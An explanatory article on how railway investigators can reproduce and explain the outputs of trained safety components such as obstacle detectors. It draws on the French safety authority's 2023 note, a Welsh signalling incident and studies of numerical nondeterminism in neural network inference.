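# Reproducing and explaining the behaviour of learned safety components in railways after authorisation

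## How railways learn from incidents, and what changes when software is learned

Before a train or piece of fixed equipment enters service, a public authority examines the evidence that it is safe and grants or refuses authorisation. Once it is in service, railway companies and public bodies collect reports of what goes wrong, work out the causes, and change equipment or procedures. The railway sector calls this later work feedback (in French, *retour d'expérience*), which includes audits and routine checks as well as the study of accidents.

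Incidents are harder to reproduce and explain when a safety function depends on a learned component, which is a subsystem whose output depends on a model with parameters set by training on data, not written by an engineer. Investigators may be unable to make the component repeat what it did, and even if they can, they may be unable to say why it did it. In its note *Artificial intelligence* (2023), the French railway safety authority (Établissement public de sécurité ferroviaire, EPSF) treats this as a matter for authorisation too. In EPSF's view, a component that nobody can examine after an accident should not enter service.

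### Authorisation before service

The same principle governs both kinds of work: a new or modified system must not lower the overall safety of the railway. EPSF calls this non-regression. It appears in European law and in two French decrees, and French engineers also know it as GAME, for *globalement au moins équivalent* ("globally at least equivalent"). The principle concerns overall safety, but when an applicant argues from explicit risk figures, the rate of each hazardous situation must stay below a limit that depends on how severe the resulting accident could be.

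Regulation (EU) No 402/2013, the common European method for assessing railway risk, defines risk as the frequency of harmful accidents and incidents together with the severity of the harm. Applicants can show that a risk is acceptable by following recognised rules, chiefly regulatory specifications and standards, or by comparing the new system with a similar one that has already proved safe enough in the same conditions. If they can do neither, they must estimate the risk explicitly, which is usual for a technology with no settled rules and no predecessor. An obstacle detector built on a trained model would almost certainly need an explicit estimate. Neither the European interoperability specifications nor the French national rules contained any requirements about machine learning when EPSF wrote.

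For electrical and electronic systems, including programmable ones, the regulation also sets numerical design objectives. If a failure could plausibly and directly cause a catastrophic accident, the designer need not reduce the risk further once the probability of failure is as low as 10⁻⁹ per hour. For a "critical" accident, the next grade down, the threshold is 10⁻⁷ per hour. A rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour is one failure in roughly 114,000 years of continuous running, but a fleet accumulates hours much faster than a single train. A thousand trains, each running 5,000 hours a year, accumulate five million hours annually. At 10⁻⁷ per hour they would have one failure every two years on average, and at 10⁻⁹ one every 200 years.

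Applicants may use a less strict figure than these objectives if they demonstrate that it still maintains the existing level of safety in the country concerned, so the minimum requirement is that safety does not get worse.

An authorisation always covers a whole vehicle or fixed installation, including its safe integration into the surrounding railway. EPSF will therefore never authorise a trained model, or the device that contains it, on its own. The applicant has to show the component's inputs and outputs, and what the rest of the train does with the outputs.

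### Feedback after service begins

A French government order of 4 January 2016 requires every rail operator to notify EPSF of safety events in its operations, with an analysis proportionate to their seriousness. More than 20,000 events a year enter the resulting database. EPSF puts particular weight on precursors, which are events that could have led to an accident in slightly different circumstances and so show a weakness before anyone is hurt.

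Railway organisations study an event more closely when there is more to learn from it. Train companies and infrastructure managers analyse the events that concern them directly. EPSF reviews all the events reported to it and shares the lessons nationally. BEA-TT, the French investigation body for land transport accidents, investigates the most serious cases without assigning blame. Britain similarly divides the work between a safety authority, ORR, and an investigation body, RAIB.

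These analysts look for the safety barrier that failed or was missing, because stopping at "the driver passed a red signal" would leave the next driver exposed to the same conditions. A barrier is any measure meant to prevent a hazard from causing an accident, such as a signal, an automatic brake, a speed limit or a driver watching the track. EPSF's *Intelligence artificielle* (2023), the French original of the note, also describes barriers at the authorisation stage, where the risk analysis identifies the risks and then sets barriers against them. Each later event is therefore a check on that analysis. If a barrier failed, somebody has to find out why. If there was none, the original analysis probably overlooked a hazard or rated it too low.

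A learned component can itself be one of these barriers. Suppose a train strikes a person and the detector at the front of the train should have triggered the brakes. Investigators must establish whether the detector failed and, if so, why. EPSF concludes that every system brought into service must be able to support this kind of analysis. For a learned component, this means investigators must be able to rerun it as it was at the time of the accident and understand the particular output it gave.

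### Written rules and trained parameters

Fully automatic metros have run since the 1980s, starting with the Port Island Line in Kobe and the VAL in Lille, so automation alone does not create the difficulty. *Machine Learning Algorithm in Railway Safety Critical Applications*, an undated conference paper by Boucault, Bahloul and ten EPSF colleagues, explains how driverless main-line trains differ. An automatic metro exchanges data with dedicated equipment along its track. The promoters of autonomous trains want them to run on existing lines without modifying anything, so the trains have to read signals designed for human eyes. Writing complete rules for what a signal looks like in rain, at dusk or against low sun is nearly impossible, and training a model on pictures of signals is much more practical.

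In conventional software, engineers write the rules. If the rules are complete, correctly coded and correctly executed, the software will behave as expected. The people checking it therefore know what to verify, and after an incident, investigators can look for a missing rule, a coding mistake or a fault in execution.

In supervised learning, the type that EPSF mainly considers, people label each example in a database with the right answer. For each example, the training algorithm compares the model's output with the label and adjusts the model's parameters when the two differ. The final parameters are numbers that no engineer chose. The software can apply them correctly and still give the wrong answer, because the numbers were wrong for that case. Checking the code does not catch this. Evidence from the training has to show whether the data represented the conditions on the line and whether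 the process arrived at good values.

A trained model can also become wrong without being modified. If the infrastructure manager installs signal gantries unlike any in the training images, EPSF regards the training as no longer valid, even though the model's parameters have not changed since authorisation.

Nobody can run a prototype for a billion hours, so engineers have to support a figure such as 10⁻⁹ per hour largely by arguing from the design. That argument is weak for a trained model. Boucault and colleagues found it difficult to envisage a formal demonstration of accuracy with the techniques then available, and assumed that the safety case would be partly statistical. Some dangerous errors may therefore get past even a careful authorisation, and railways then have to rely on feedback to find them.

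### An obstacle detector as a running example

Both EPSF texts use the same simplified case. A camera films the track in front of a train, and a learned component classifies the images into six categories: no obstacle, human, animal, tree, rock or smoke. The train then responds automatically. Smoke differs from the other categories because it may come from a fire beside the line. A train that stopped next to the fire could catch light, so the safest response is to pass quickly.

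| Output | What the train does | Main danger if the output is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No obstacle | Keeps its traction setting | Collision with whatever is on the track |
| Human, animal, tree or rock | Applies the emergency brake | Stopping beside a fire, if the object was really smoke |
| Smoke | Accelerates to the maximum permitted speed | Collision at a higher speed |

If the detector labels a person as a rock, the train still brakes and safety is unaffected, but if it labels them as smoke, the train speeds up towards them. An overall score, such as the percentage of images classified correctly, is a poor guide to safety because it gives both mistakes equal weight. EPSF wants to know how reliably the component recognises that the track is clear and how reliably it recognises smoke. The first figure goes into the safety case for collisions, and the second is relevant to fire as well.

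EPSF uses "accurate" here to mean that an output is the expected one and arrives in time to be used. A detector is not accurate if it correctly reports a person too late for the train to stop before reaching them. An accuracy figure applies only within a scope of use, meaning the speeds, light, weather and other conditions for which the applicant has shown the system to be safe. The safety case must guarantee that the train does not operate outside this scope.

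The example is simplified for teaching, and a real train would combine several sensors, but it shows what an investigator needs to know. If a train hits someone, the detector may have reported "no obstacle" or "smoke", or it may have correctly reported "human" while the braking system did nothing. Each failure needs a different correction, and the wreckage alone will not always show which one occurred.

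### Acting directly and advising a person

The obstacle detector is directly involved in a safety action because no person routinely reviews its output before the train responds. EPSF puts a component in this class even when conventional, proven software makes the final decision, as long as that software relies on the model's output. If the detector outputs "smoke" instead of "human", proven braking logic will respond wrongly even though it is working as designed.

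EPSF also considered models that make the safety decision themselves, such as one that receives sensor data and decides whether to brake. It set these aside because it judged that they needed deeper study. Its detailed requirements therefore concern perception, which it thought a sensible place to start.

In other uses the model only informs a person, who then decides. EPSF's example is a system that analyses rails for developing cracks and proposes preventive maintenance. The safety argument then depends on the person as well as the software. Maintenance staff need training in what the system can and cannot do, an independent way to confirm or reject its findings, and reminders that even an efficient system can be wrong.

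A person in the loop offers less protection against missed detections than against false alarms, because people can only question what the system shows them. An inspector who receives a false alarm can go and look at the rail, but has no reason to go if the system misses a crack. EPSF assumes that the operator cannot exercise any critical judgement on a missing report. For missed detections, an advisory system is therefore not so different from one that acts directly. Both need feedback from later events, which may be the first sign that there was something to detect.

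### The EPSF note and its four requirements

An internal working group at EPSF wrote the note, dated 23 October 2023. In the foreword, EPSF says that it "has no expertise in the field of machine learning". It offers its current understanding to start a discussion between machine learning specialists and railway safety specialists. The working group took outside advice, including from the Heudiasyc laboratory at the Compiègne university of technology, the certification team of the DEEL research project on dependable machine learning, and engineers at the national railway SNCF.

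The text's status is a little ambiguous. The English version describes itself as a note, but the foreword of the French version uses the word *doctrine*, which suggests a settled position. Both versions present the content as a first reflection that represents EPSF alone. Yet EPSF also writes that, to be authorised, systems with learned components must meet certain requirements, some of which probably call for further research. Although the text is not a regulation, an applicant in France would be unwise to treat it as optional.

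The requirements are these:

- **R1:** the applicant must be able to determine and demonstrate a level of accuracy for each output within a given scope of use.
- **R2:** a monitoring process must ensure that this accuracy lasts over time.
- **R3:** after an incident or accident, it must be possible to reproduce what the component did.
- **R4:** the people concerned must have the skills and tools to examine the component's output critically.

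Boucault and colleagues list the same four in almost the same words, so the position was not improvised for the note. The main change is that the open questions attached to them grew from fifteen to sixteen. The added question is whether anyone can monitor, during operation, that the use of the component remains appropriate.

EPSF does not appear to have revised the note since. The French and English texts are both marked V1, and there is no known later version. The sixteen questions remain formally open, although research and railway practice have developed since 2023.

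### Learned components on the railway in 2026

Driverless main-line trains have since come much closer to reality, but the most prominent German project has kept trained models out of its safety functions. That project, AutomatedTrain, aimed to move empty trains between the depot and their first station without a driver. According to Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *AutomatedTrain* (2026), the brochure on the project's final results, a Siemens train covered such a route at a test centre at up to 40 km/h while checking the track for obstacles. A second train carried an obstacle detection system on the Stuttgart suburban network in "shadow mode", in which the system monitored the track but had no control over the train. A qualified driver drove all the runs on public lines because the vehicle is not authorised to run there without one, according to Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *Equipping an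 Electric Multiple Unit with a Sensor-Based Obstacle Detection System* (2026).

Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *AutomatedTrain* (2025) cites current standards as the reason the project plans no safety-relevant function based on artificial intelligence or machine learning. The project's system does not classify the objects it detects on the track. It reacts to all of them in the same way, partly because this simplifies approval. The system therefore never has to distinguish a person from a rock, and the train cannot speed up because it has mistaken someone for smoke. However, it also cannot treat a real fire differently from a fallen tree.

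Siemens' *AutomatedTrain showcases the future of driverless rail travel* presents the result as proof that fully automated driving is feasible in open rail systems. The trials support a narrower claim, because the driverless runs took place at a test centre and the project's use case excluded passengers and level crossings. The German sector also does not expect to do without trained models permanently. Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *Digital Twin for Fully Automated Rail Operations* describes purposefully trained AI as crucial for safe, fully autonomous running on open networks. The data sets AutomatedTrain offers already include labels for people, animals and smoke, which are nearly the same categories as those of EPSF's imaginary detector.

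Trials elsewhere in Europe have tested systems more like that detector. Europe's Rail, the European Union's rail research partnership, describes a Dutch demonstration in September 2025 in which a train obeyed lineside signals and identified buffer stops, vehicles, other trains and test dummies along the track. The partnership aims to make fully driverless trains possible by 2030.

The Czech manufacturer AŽD has carried passengers on its experimental train EDITA, which runs on a 24-kilometre rural line between Kopidlno and Dolní Bousov. DW's *Europe's first driverless train launched in Czech Republic* (2025) reports that the train uses AI to detect obstacles and to control traction and braking. According to AŽD, it travelled more than 3,000 kilometres with passengers between April and early October 2025 with no technical malfunction of the software or controls. It stopped only for real obstacles,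 including a herd of sheep, a hare and a doe.

Those stops are encouraging, but the maker reported them itself, and a list of stops would not include an obstacle that the train failed to detect and happened not to hit. The distance is also short. At an average of 30 km/h, 3,000 kilometres takes a hundred hours, whereas a European design objective is one catastrophic failure in a billion hours.

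## What it means to reproduce an event

R3, EPSF's reproducibility requirement, is meant to let investigators establish whether a learned component was responsible for a dangerous situation, which depends on whether its output was adequate. R4 covers why an output was inadequate.

According to EPSF, to reproduce an event, investigators must be able to use the component in the state it was in at the time, and they must know the input it received. The "state" is everything inside the component, apart from its current input, that affects its output. The output *y* is then a function of the input *x* and the state *s*, written *y* = *f*(*x*, *s*). A replay means running the component again in its recorded state on the recorded input. The component is reproducible if the replay gives the same *y* that the component gave on the train.

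Besides EPSF's two conditions, that definition requires knowing what *y* was. If the train kept no record of the detector's output, investigators can compute an output afterwards but have nothing to check it against.

### Replaying, repeating and retraining

Suppose a train with EPSF's imaginary obstacle detector hits a person at dusk. Investigators could send a train back to the same place at the same hour, put a dummy on the track and see whether the detector finds it. This would repeat the event but not replay it, because the light and the dummy would differ a little from the original scene and the camera would deliver different images. If the detector finds the dummy, that does not show that it found the person. The test is more useful for judging how well the detector performs in similar conditions. It may also be impossible to arrange. In *Investigating Software Failures* (2021), a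 set of slides, RAIB inspector Richard Brown ruled out re-creating a signalling failure on the working railway and left all the testing to the supplier's laboratory.

Retraining is even further from a replay, because it produces a new model. EPSF points out that training a deep neural network may reach only a local minimum, a set of parameters that no small change would improve, although better sets may exist. A second training run on the same data can settle on different parameters, and the new model may label the fatal image correctly. Investigators would learn something about the training process from this, but not what the component did on the train.

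A replay cannot show what would have happened next if the component had given a different output. *Industry Best Practices in Robotics Software Engineering*, a 2022 paper, describes two ways the self-driving car company Waymo reruns its driving logs. In an open-loop run, the software processes the recorded input from a single moment. In a closed-loop run, the simulation starts from a recorded moment and continues with simulated data, so the car's new behaviour can change what it encounters next.

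R3 calls for the open-loop kind. If the replayed detector outputs "human" and the train brakes, the later images in the recording no longer apply, because a braking train would have been further back. Continuing the replay can then give misleading results. In the test bed for driving software presented in *AETHER* (2026), 39 to 47% of test episodes ended in a collision when the other vehicles kept to their recorded paths, mostly because a recorded vehicle drove into a car that had left its own recorded path. Letting the other vehicles react reduced the collisions that were not the software's fault from 195 to 9 in 656 paired episodes. An ordinary braking calculation is probably more reliable than a longer replay for finding out whether a train could have stopped in time.

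### How closely a replay has to agree

A replay can match the original event at three strengths:

- **Identical numbers:** every output value is the same, down to the last bit.
- **The same safety decision:** the values may differ slightly, but the train would have done the same thing at the same moment.
- **The same frequency of outcomes:** single runs may differ, but over many runs each outcome appears as often as it would in service under the same conditions.

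To decide whether the detector failed, an investigator needs to reproduce its safety decision. If the detector gave "human" a score of 0.81 on the train and 0.80999 in the laboratory, the decision would be the same, as it would be even if the label changed from "human" to "rock". Timing also matters, because a train at 120 km/h covers about 17 metres in half a second. Processors that round differently can produce tiny numerical differences, but these matter only close to a threshold. If the train brakes at a score of 0.6 or above, it would brake at 0.600001 but not at 0.599999.

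Identical numbers help investigators check the replay itself. The track is clear most of the time, so a replay using the wrong software version would still produce the same decision as the train on nearly every image. Matching decisions are therefore weak evidence that the investigators have recovered the right state. If thousands of scores from the minutes before the collision match exactly, a wrong version or a missing setting is very unlikely.

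When the output depends on something that nobody recorded, such as the order in which two programs finished, investigators can at best reproduce how often each output occurs. They cannot establish what happened on the day, but they can estimate how often the same situation would produce the same failure, which a safety authority needs to know when deciding whether similar trains may keep running. The estimate takes many replays. If a failure occurs in 1% of replays, there is a 37% chance that 100 replays will not show it. After *n* replays without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (at 95% confidence), so supporting a claim that the rate is below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 replays without a failure.

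### Whether freezing the model is enough

EPSF provisionally holds that the model must stop learning when it enters service. A model whose parameters no longer change is called frozen. But EPSF also asks, in question Q3.1, whether freezing is both necessary and sufficient for R3.

A model does not strictly have to be frozen for an event to be reproducible. If a detector adjusts its parameters every night using the day's images, and the operator keeps a dated copy of each night's parameters, investigators can load the right copy and replay the event as they would with a frozen model. A model that learns continuously is much harder to archive. A model with 50 million parameters takes up about 200 megabytes, so saving a copy after each of 20 images a second would produce 4 gigabytes of data every second. The alternative is to log every adjustment and repeat them exactly, in order.

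The better argument for freezing the model is that the applicant demonstrated its accuracy for authorisation with one set of parameters, and that evidence does not automatically apply to whatever the model learns later. A model that keeps learning could satisfy R3 with a perfect archive and still fail R1. The operator can still improve a frozen model by retraining it away from the railway, testing it and installing it as a new fixed version.

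Freezing is clearly not sufficient, because it fixes only the parameters. The rest of the state can still change:

| Part of the state | How a change can affect the output |
|---|---|
| Preprocessing code | Crops or brightens the image differently, so the model receives different numbers |
| Sensor calibration | Places an object beside the track instead of on it |
| Thresholds | Decide whether a given score for "human" triggers the brakes |
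| Tracker memory | Confirms or suppresses a detection because of earlier frames |
| Software libraries | Perform the same operation by another method, with different rounding |
| Hardware | Rounds differently, runs more slowly or makes a calculation error |

EPSF allows the hardware configuration in service to differ from the one used for training, but requires it to be the same as in the validation tests. Investigators therefore know which configuration they have to obtain or rebuild.

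What counts as state also depends on where in the processing chain the recording is made. EPSF warns that ageing sensors or a windscreen of a different colour can make a component less accurate over time. If the train records the camera's images, both effects are already in the recorded input, and investigators can replay the event without knowing about either. They still need the calibration values, because software applies those after the image leaves the camera.

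Reproducing an event can also depend on timing. Menard, Goens and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Determinism in Adaptive AUTOSAR*, call a program deterministic if it has exactly one behaviour for a given initial state and inputs. They examined a demonstration brake assistant for cars, in which camera images pass through a chain of five programs. Each program runs every 50 milliseconds and reads from a buffer that holds only one item. If a program runs slightly late, a newer image may already have replaced the one it should have read. Menard and colleagues found that the application was not deterministic, and warned that the consequences could be fatal in a real vehicle. They also note that the railway industry often uses special programming languages to prevent this kind of variation. Perception software from robotics may not have this protection.

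In *RSLCPP*, Sagmeister, Weinmann and colleagues (2026) measured the effect using ROS 2, a widely used framework in which separate programs exchange messages. They ran the same position-tracking software 100 times on the same recorded laser-scanner data. On one processor every run gave the same result. On two others the position error varied considerably from run to run, and on a small, slow processor the software lost its position because it could not process the data fast enough. When the researchers imposed a fixed order of execution, every run on every processor gave identical results.

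Running programs in a fixed order in the laboratory makes a replay give the same result every time, but that result may not match what happened on the train if its programs ran in a different order during the event. The software on the train therefore has to follow a fixed order too, or log the order it followed. *Pylot* (2021) describes an experimental platform for self-driving cars that uses a fixed order. It uses special messages to control when each part does its computation, and it can log the sensor data and the outputs of internal modules for later replay.

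### Three hard cases

**Two identical trains, one of which received an update overnight.** Something similar happened in Britain on 9 August 2019, when several generators disconnected and the frequency of the electricity supply fell from 50 to 48.8 hertz. According to ORR's *Report following railway power disruption on 9th August 2019* (2020), 29 trains of two closely related classes shut down. Siemens was introducing a software update gradually, so trains within the fleet had different versions. Trains with the older version went into a temporary lock-out that the driver could clear. The newer version imposed a permanent one that only a technician with a laptop could remove. Drivers restored seven trains, and 22 had to wait for a technician. (The report's conclusion gives 30 trains needing a technician, which does not fit its own total.)

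No model was learning on these trains, and both versions worked as designed. An investigator who assumed the whole fleet ran the same software would have reproduced the wrong behaviour for some trains. With a learned component, the mistake would be harder to notice, because people can't tell how two versions differ in behaviour by reading their parameters. The operator therefore needs a record of the exact version of every item in the table above, for each train at each moment.

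Many detectors require confirmation from several frames so that a single bad image does not stop the train. Suppose one reports an obstacle only after detecting it in three of the last five frames. If investigators replay only the frame from the moment of the event, the detector's memory of earlier frames starts empty and it cannot report an obstacle, whatever the image shows. Investigators have to start the replay at least four frames earlier or load a saved copy of the memory.

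Other trackers have no sharp cut-off. If a tracker keeps a running average that gives 90% weight to the past and 10% to the present frame, the influence of an old frame falls below 1% after 44 frames, or about two seconds at 20 frames a second. A replay that starts several seconds before the event should then give the same decision, though perhaps not identical numbers. Some memory lasts much longer. If a detector measures its camera's alignment when the train starts up in the morning, an error in that measurement may persist all day, and its source will not appear in a recording of the last few minutes.

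If a replay gives "obstacle" where the train recorded "clear", it has failed to reproduce the event, even though "obstacle" is the correct answer. The result does not establish that the detector was working and the fault lay elsewhere. The laboratory may have the wrong version, threshold or memory. The train may have skipped the frame, or damaged it after the point of recording. Its processor may have made a calculation error. The detector may also have output "obstacle" so late that the train was still acting on an earlier "clear".

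When a replay doesn't match the outputs recorded on the train, investigators can narrow down the cause by finding the first frame at which they differ. If they differ from the beginning of the recording, the laboratory setup is probably wrong. If they match exactly until two seconds before the collision, the version and settings are probably right, and a temporary cause such as a lost frame becomes more likely. If repeated replays disagree with one another, investigators can only report how often each result occurs. The comparison requires the train to have recorded its outputs as well as its inputs.

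### The Cambrian Coast incident

An incident in Wales, which involved no machine learning, shows how much investigators can establish when part of the system's state has been lost. RAIB's *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019) describes a line without lineside signals, where a control centre sends each train its permission to proceed and its maximum speed by radio. In October 2017 the line had seven temporary speed restrictions, all meant to give people at level crossings enough warning of a train.

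Just after 23:00 on 19 October, the computer that sends these messages restarted automatically, as it did 10 to 12 times a year. It kept temporary restrictions in volatile memory, which loses its contents in a restart, and relied on a separate server to send them again. One part of that server's program had stopped, so the restrictions never arrived. The same part supplied the signallers' display, which kept showing the old information. The signallers checked it, as the procedure required, saw all the restrictions in place and let trains run.

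The next morning, three trains passed and their drivers reported nothing. At about 10:02 the fourth went through a 30 km/h restriction at around 80 km/h, and its driver reported a fault with the information on the cab display. Nobody was hurt. A technician restarted the computer at about 10:11. After several more attempts to restore the restrictions, a support engineer advised deleting the server's database and entering the restrictions again by hand. Staff saved one log but not the server's event log or its database, because these had never been useful before. Neither Network Rail, which runs the infrastructure, nor the supplier had given them guidance on what to keep.

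The supplier, by then part of Hitachi, built a replica of the system in a laboratory in France. Few of the original design records survived, so its engineers had to study the software itself to work out how it operated. When they deliberately stopped the suspect part of the program, the system behaved just as it had in Wales, with no alarm. They then looked for something that could stop that part in normal use. A corrupted database entry did so and produced an "unknown exception" message. The technician in Wales had seen the same message on 20 October while testing one of the servers.

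RAIB was certain that a corrupted database would cause the restrictions to disappear, but it could only call corruption the probable cause of this incident. It could not rule out electrical interference, a power supply problem or a timing fault. Brown notes in his slides that finding one failure that matches the evidence "doesn't mean there isn't another". RAIB also could not establish how the corruption had arisen. An earlier log showed that the data had been correct after a restart on 27 September, so any corruption must have happened in the following three weeks.

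The engineers reproduced the same unsafe behaviour from a plausible cause, but they had to guess at the state they needed to restore, so this was not a replay by EPSF's standard. Reproducing the behaviour was enough to expose the design flaw, which let a single failure remove the restrictions and also hide their absence from the people checking. RAIB considered its lessons about the design valid even if something other than corruption had started the failure.

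### What RAIB recommended about keeping data

RAIB recommended that Network Rail and Hitachi introduce a procedure for capturing and keeping data after any future safety failure on the Cambrian lines, with extra equipment if appropriate. It also asked Network Rail to improve the capture of such data more widely, and to write a procedure for buying safety-critical software, covering version control and the data needed for investigations.

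Hitachi responded to the local recommendation with an instruction to save data before anyone restarts the system after a dangerous failure. ORR accepted that this implemented the recommendation, according to a letter from Oliver Stewart (2021), who handles RAIB's recommendations at ORR. Network Rail had said earlier that fitting a data logger as a separate project would be lengthy and costly. The instruction helps only if people recognise a dangerous failure while trains are waiting. In 2017 the first restart came about nine minutes after the train had passed through the restriction.

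The recommendation on buying software led to a British industry standard, RSSB's *Client Safety Assurance of High Integrity Software-Based Systems for Railway Applications*, and ORR closed the recommendation in a letter from Stewart (2023). For the wider recommendation on learning from software failures, the closing letter from Stewart (2024) mainly cites a library of case studies, which spreads lessons but does not itself preserve data. The same letter also reports a more direct correction to the Cambrian computer, which since May 2022 has kept temporary restrictions in memory that survives a restart.

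### What learning adds

Most obstacles to reproducing an event also exist in conventional software. Staff can overwrite logs, trains can run different software versions, and a fault can remain unnoticed in a system's memory for weeks. Simon French, then Chief Inspector of Rail Accidents, was referring to software written by engineers when he said in a statement on RAIB's website that digital systems often consist of "black boxes" whose workings and interactions are hard to know.

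A learned component can be easier to investigate in one respect. A frozen detector that processes each image separately has no history to reconstruct, and once investigators have the right version, they can run it on thousands of images in an afternoon.

However, lost evidence is harder to replace when a component is learned. The signallers in Wales kept a printed list of the speed restrictions, so anyone could enter the same data again. A single high-definition colour image contains about six million numbers, which no witness can supply. Engineers who lose a conventional program can usually rebuild it from its source code, but if they lose a model's parameters, retraining will probably produce a different model. If a model learns in service, every change in its parameters creates another version to preserve.

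A successful replay is also less informative when the component is learned. The University of York's *Provision for investigation of incidents and accidents*, guidance on robots and autonomous systems, says that investigators often need both the data from before an accident and the ability to interpret it. On the Cambrian line some of the data was missing, but once the engineers had reproduced the failure, they could trace it to one part of the program and a mismatch in the database. With a learned detector, investigators might have all the data and reproduce the "no obstacle" output exactly, but there would be no faulty instruction to find.

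## Why the same model and input can give different outputs

The formulas in a frozen image detector contain no random step, so they have only one correct result for a given image. Computers approximate that result, and two computers, or two runs on the same computer, can approximate it differently. The scores usually agree to about six digits, which is close enough for almost any braking decision, but a replay that has to match the train's recorded numbers exactly can fail.

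### Rounding and the order of addition

Many networks use 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, which keeps about seven significant digits of each number. After every operation, the computer rounds the result to the nearest number it can store. Near 100 million these numbers are 8 apart, so adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000 again. The order of the steps then decides the answer:

- (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0
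- (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

In exact arithmetic, both lines equal 1. Networks seldom combine numbers of such different sizes, so their rounding errors are usually far smaller, but there are many of them. A convolution, a common operation in image models, moves a small grid of parameters across the image. At each position, the computer multiplies the parameters by the pixel values beneath them and adds the products. A single layer of even a small image classifier can take about a million multiplications.

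### What changes the order

Engineers rarely choose the order of these additions themselves. Software libraries choose it, mostly for speed, and the fastest order depends on the hardware.

A processor adds faster if it keeps several running totals at once. A processor with 256-bit registers can handle eight 32-bit numbers at a time, and one with 512-bit registers can handle sixteen, so they divide the same sum differently. *Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks* (Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme, 2023) compared nine Intel and AMD processor designs running the same model on the same image. The designs gave five different outputs with two cores but only three with sixteen, because each core then had too little work to use its widest registers.

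Graphics processors (GPUs) divide work among thousands of threads. In some operations, each thread adds its part to a shared total as soon as it finishes. The order of the additions can therefore vary from one run to the next, and so can the result, even on the same chip. *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect on a network that classifies scientific papers. Letting the order vary changed about 12% of the output values, but the average relative change across all the values was less than three parts per million.

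Software can also calculate a convolution in several ways that are mathematically equivalent but round at different points. On a GPU, the TensorFlow library times each available routine once before it processes the first image, then keeps the fastest. A brief delay elsewhere in the computer can change which one is fastest. Schlögl and colleagues ran one model on one image 33 times on the same GPU, starting a new session each time, and got four different outputs. A train's computer that works this way could choose different routines from one day to the next, even if every version number is the same. Investigators therefore also have to recover which routines it chose.

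Libraries can process several images together as a batch, and the batch size can also affect the order of the calculations. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), a study of language models, treats batch size as the factor that makes results vary on a single GPU. If a train's detector processes images from two cameras together, replaying one camera's images alone may not reproduce the original outputs to the last digit.

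Compilers, which translate source code into processor instructions, can also change the output. Many can merge a multiplication and an addition into one instruction that rounds once instead of twice. In arithmetic with two significant digits, 1.2 × 1.3 − 1.5 gives 0.1 if the computer first rounds 1.56 to 1.6, but 0.06 if it rounds only at the end. Some processors also keep intermediate results at extra precision in their registers, and round them only when the compiler runs short of registers and moves them to memory (Valot, Fabre and colleagues, 2025, *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*).

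Changing the chip can alter all of this at once, because the new chip may have wider registers, more cores and different routines.

### From the last digit to the braking decision

Suppose the obstacle detector runs on two computers that add numbers in different orders, and both receive the same image. After the first convolution, some values differ in the last digit. Many networks then set every negative value to zero, which removes any difference between values that were negative on both computers. A pooling step removes some more differences by keeping only the largest of several neighbouring values. The next convolution carries the remaining differences into new sums and adds new rounding errors. When Schlögl and colleagues followed this process through the 60 layers of a classifier, the number of distinct results mostly grew, but it fell at one convolution because earlier deviations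 had cancelled out.

If the final scores for "human" differ by 0.0000007, the computers make different decisions only when their scores fall on opposite sides of the braking threshold of 0.6 used earlier, as 0.5999996 and 0.6000003 do.

Small numerical differences can also change the label when two categories have nearly equal scores. In conference slides by Schlögl and colleagues, a model labelled one picture "shirt" on both an Intel and an AMD processor, with scores of 0.98742348 and 0.98742346 respectively. It labelled another picture, found by deliberate search, "shirt" on the Intel processor with a score of 0.50000011 and "coat" on the AMD processor with a score of 0.49999996.

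If scores were spread evenly between 0 and 1, a difference of 0.0000007 between the two computers' scores would put them on opposite sides of the threshold for 0.7 images in every million. On a train processing 20 images a second, they would disagree about roughly one image every 20 hours. Real detectors give most images scores well away from the threshold, so disagreements should be rarer.

When the train approaches a person, though, the score has to cross the threshold at some point. It will normally change by far more than the rounding difference from one image to the next, so a flip will probably make braking start one image earlier or later, or about 1.7 metres at 120 km/h. Rounding alone probably adds very little to the risk of a collision. It is more of a problem for investigators, who may get "no obstacle" for an image on which the train braked and wrongly conclude that they have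 loaded the wrong version.

### Experiments with image models

In the largest test, Schlögl and colleagues ran the same version of TensorFlow on 75 hardware configurations and got up to 26 different sets of scores for a fixed model and image. The 64 configurations with ordinary processors gave between 3 and 16 different outputs, depending on the model, but each configuration gave the same output every time. The 11 GPUs were less stable, and 39 of their 99 outputs varied between runs. The label seldom changed for natural images, but an applicant would need a measured rate for a safety case.

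Investigators can sometimes use these differences. *Forensicability of Deep Neural Network Inference Pipelines* (Schlögl, Kupek and Böhme, 2021) sorted nine processors by their exact outputs and found four to six groups, depending on the model. The last digits of a recorded score may therefore indicate what kind of processor calculated it, which could reveal an undocumented hardware change on a train.

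Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment*, report much more frequent disagreements, but on images altered to cause them. They compared medical image models running on one GPU with the same models running on two or four. A search program changed each image's pixel values slightly, by at most 0.03, until the two set-ups disagreed or the program ran out of attempts. The results differed for 21 to 43% of images with two ordinary image models, and for 32 to 98% with models that combine images and text. These percentages measure how often the search could find a disagreement close to a real image, not how often an ordinary camera image would cause one, so they are more relevant to deliberate tampering.

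### Why language models vary more

A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens, and each new token becomes part of the input for the next. One changed token can therefore change everything after it. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows two runs of the same model on the same question. At one point, the most likely next words were "know" (49.75%) and "have" (43.91%) in the first run, but "have" (46.65%) and "know" (46.64%) in the second, and the answers diverged from there.

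One study tested four models in 12 configurations, covering every combination of two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. The models always chose the most probable token, so there was no deliberate randomness. In a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits, one model's accuracy on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the configurations, and the length of its answers varied by about 9,000 tokens. With 32-bit arithmetic, nearly all of the variation disappeared.

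Wang and colleagues also tested a medical language model on unaltered questions. Splitting the model across two GPUs changed its output for 25.5% of 48,622 questions in one collection and 45.8% of 16,407 in another.

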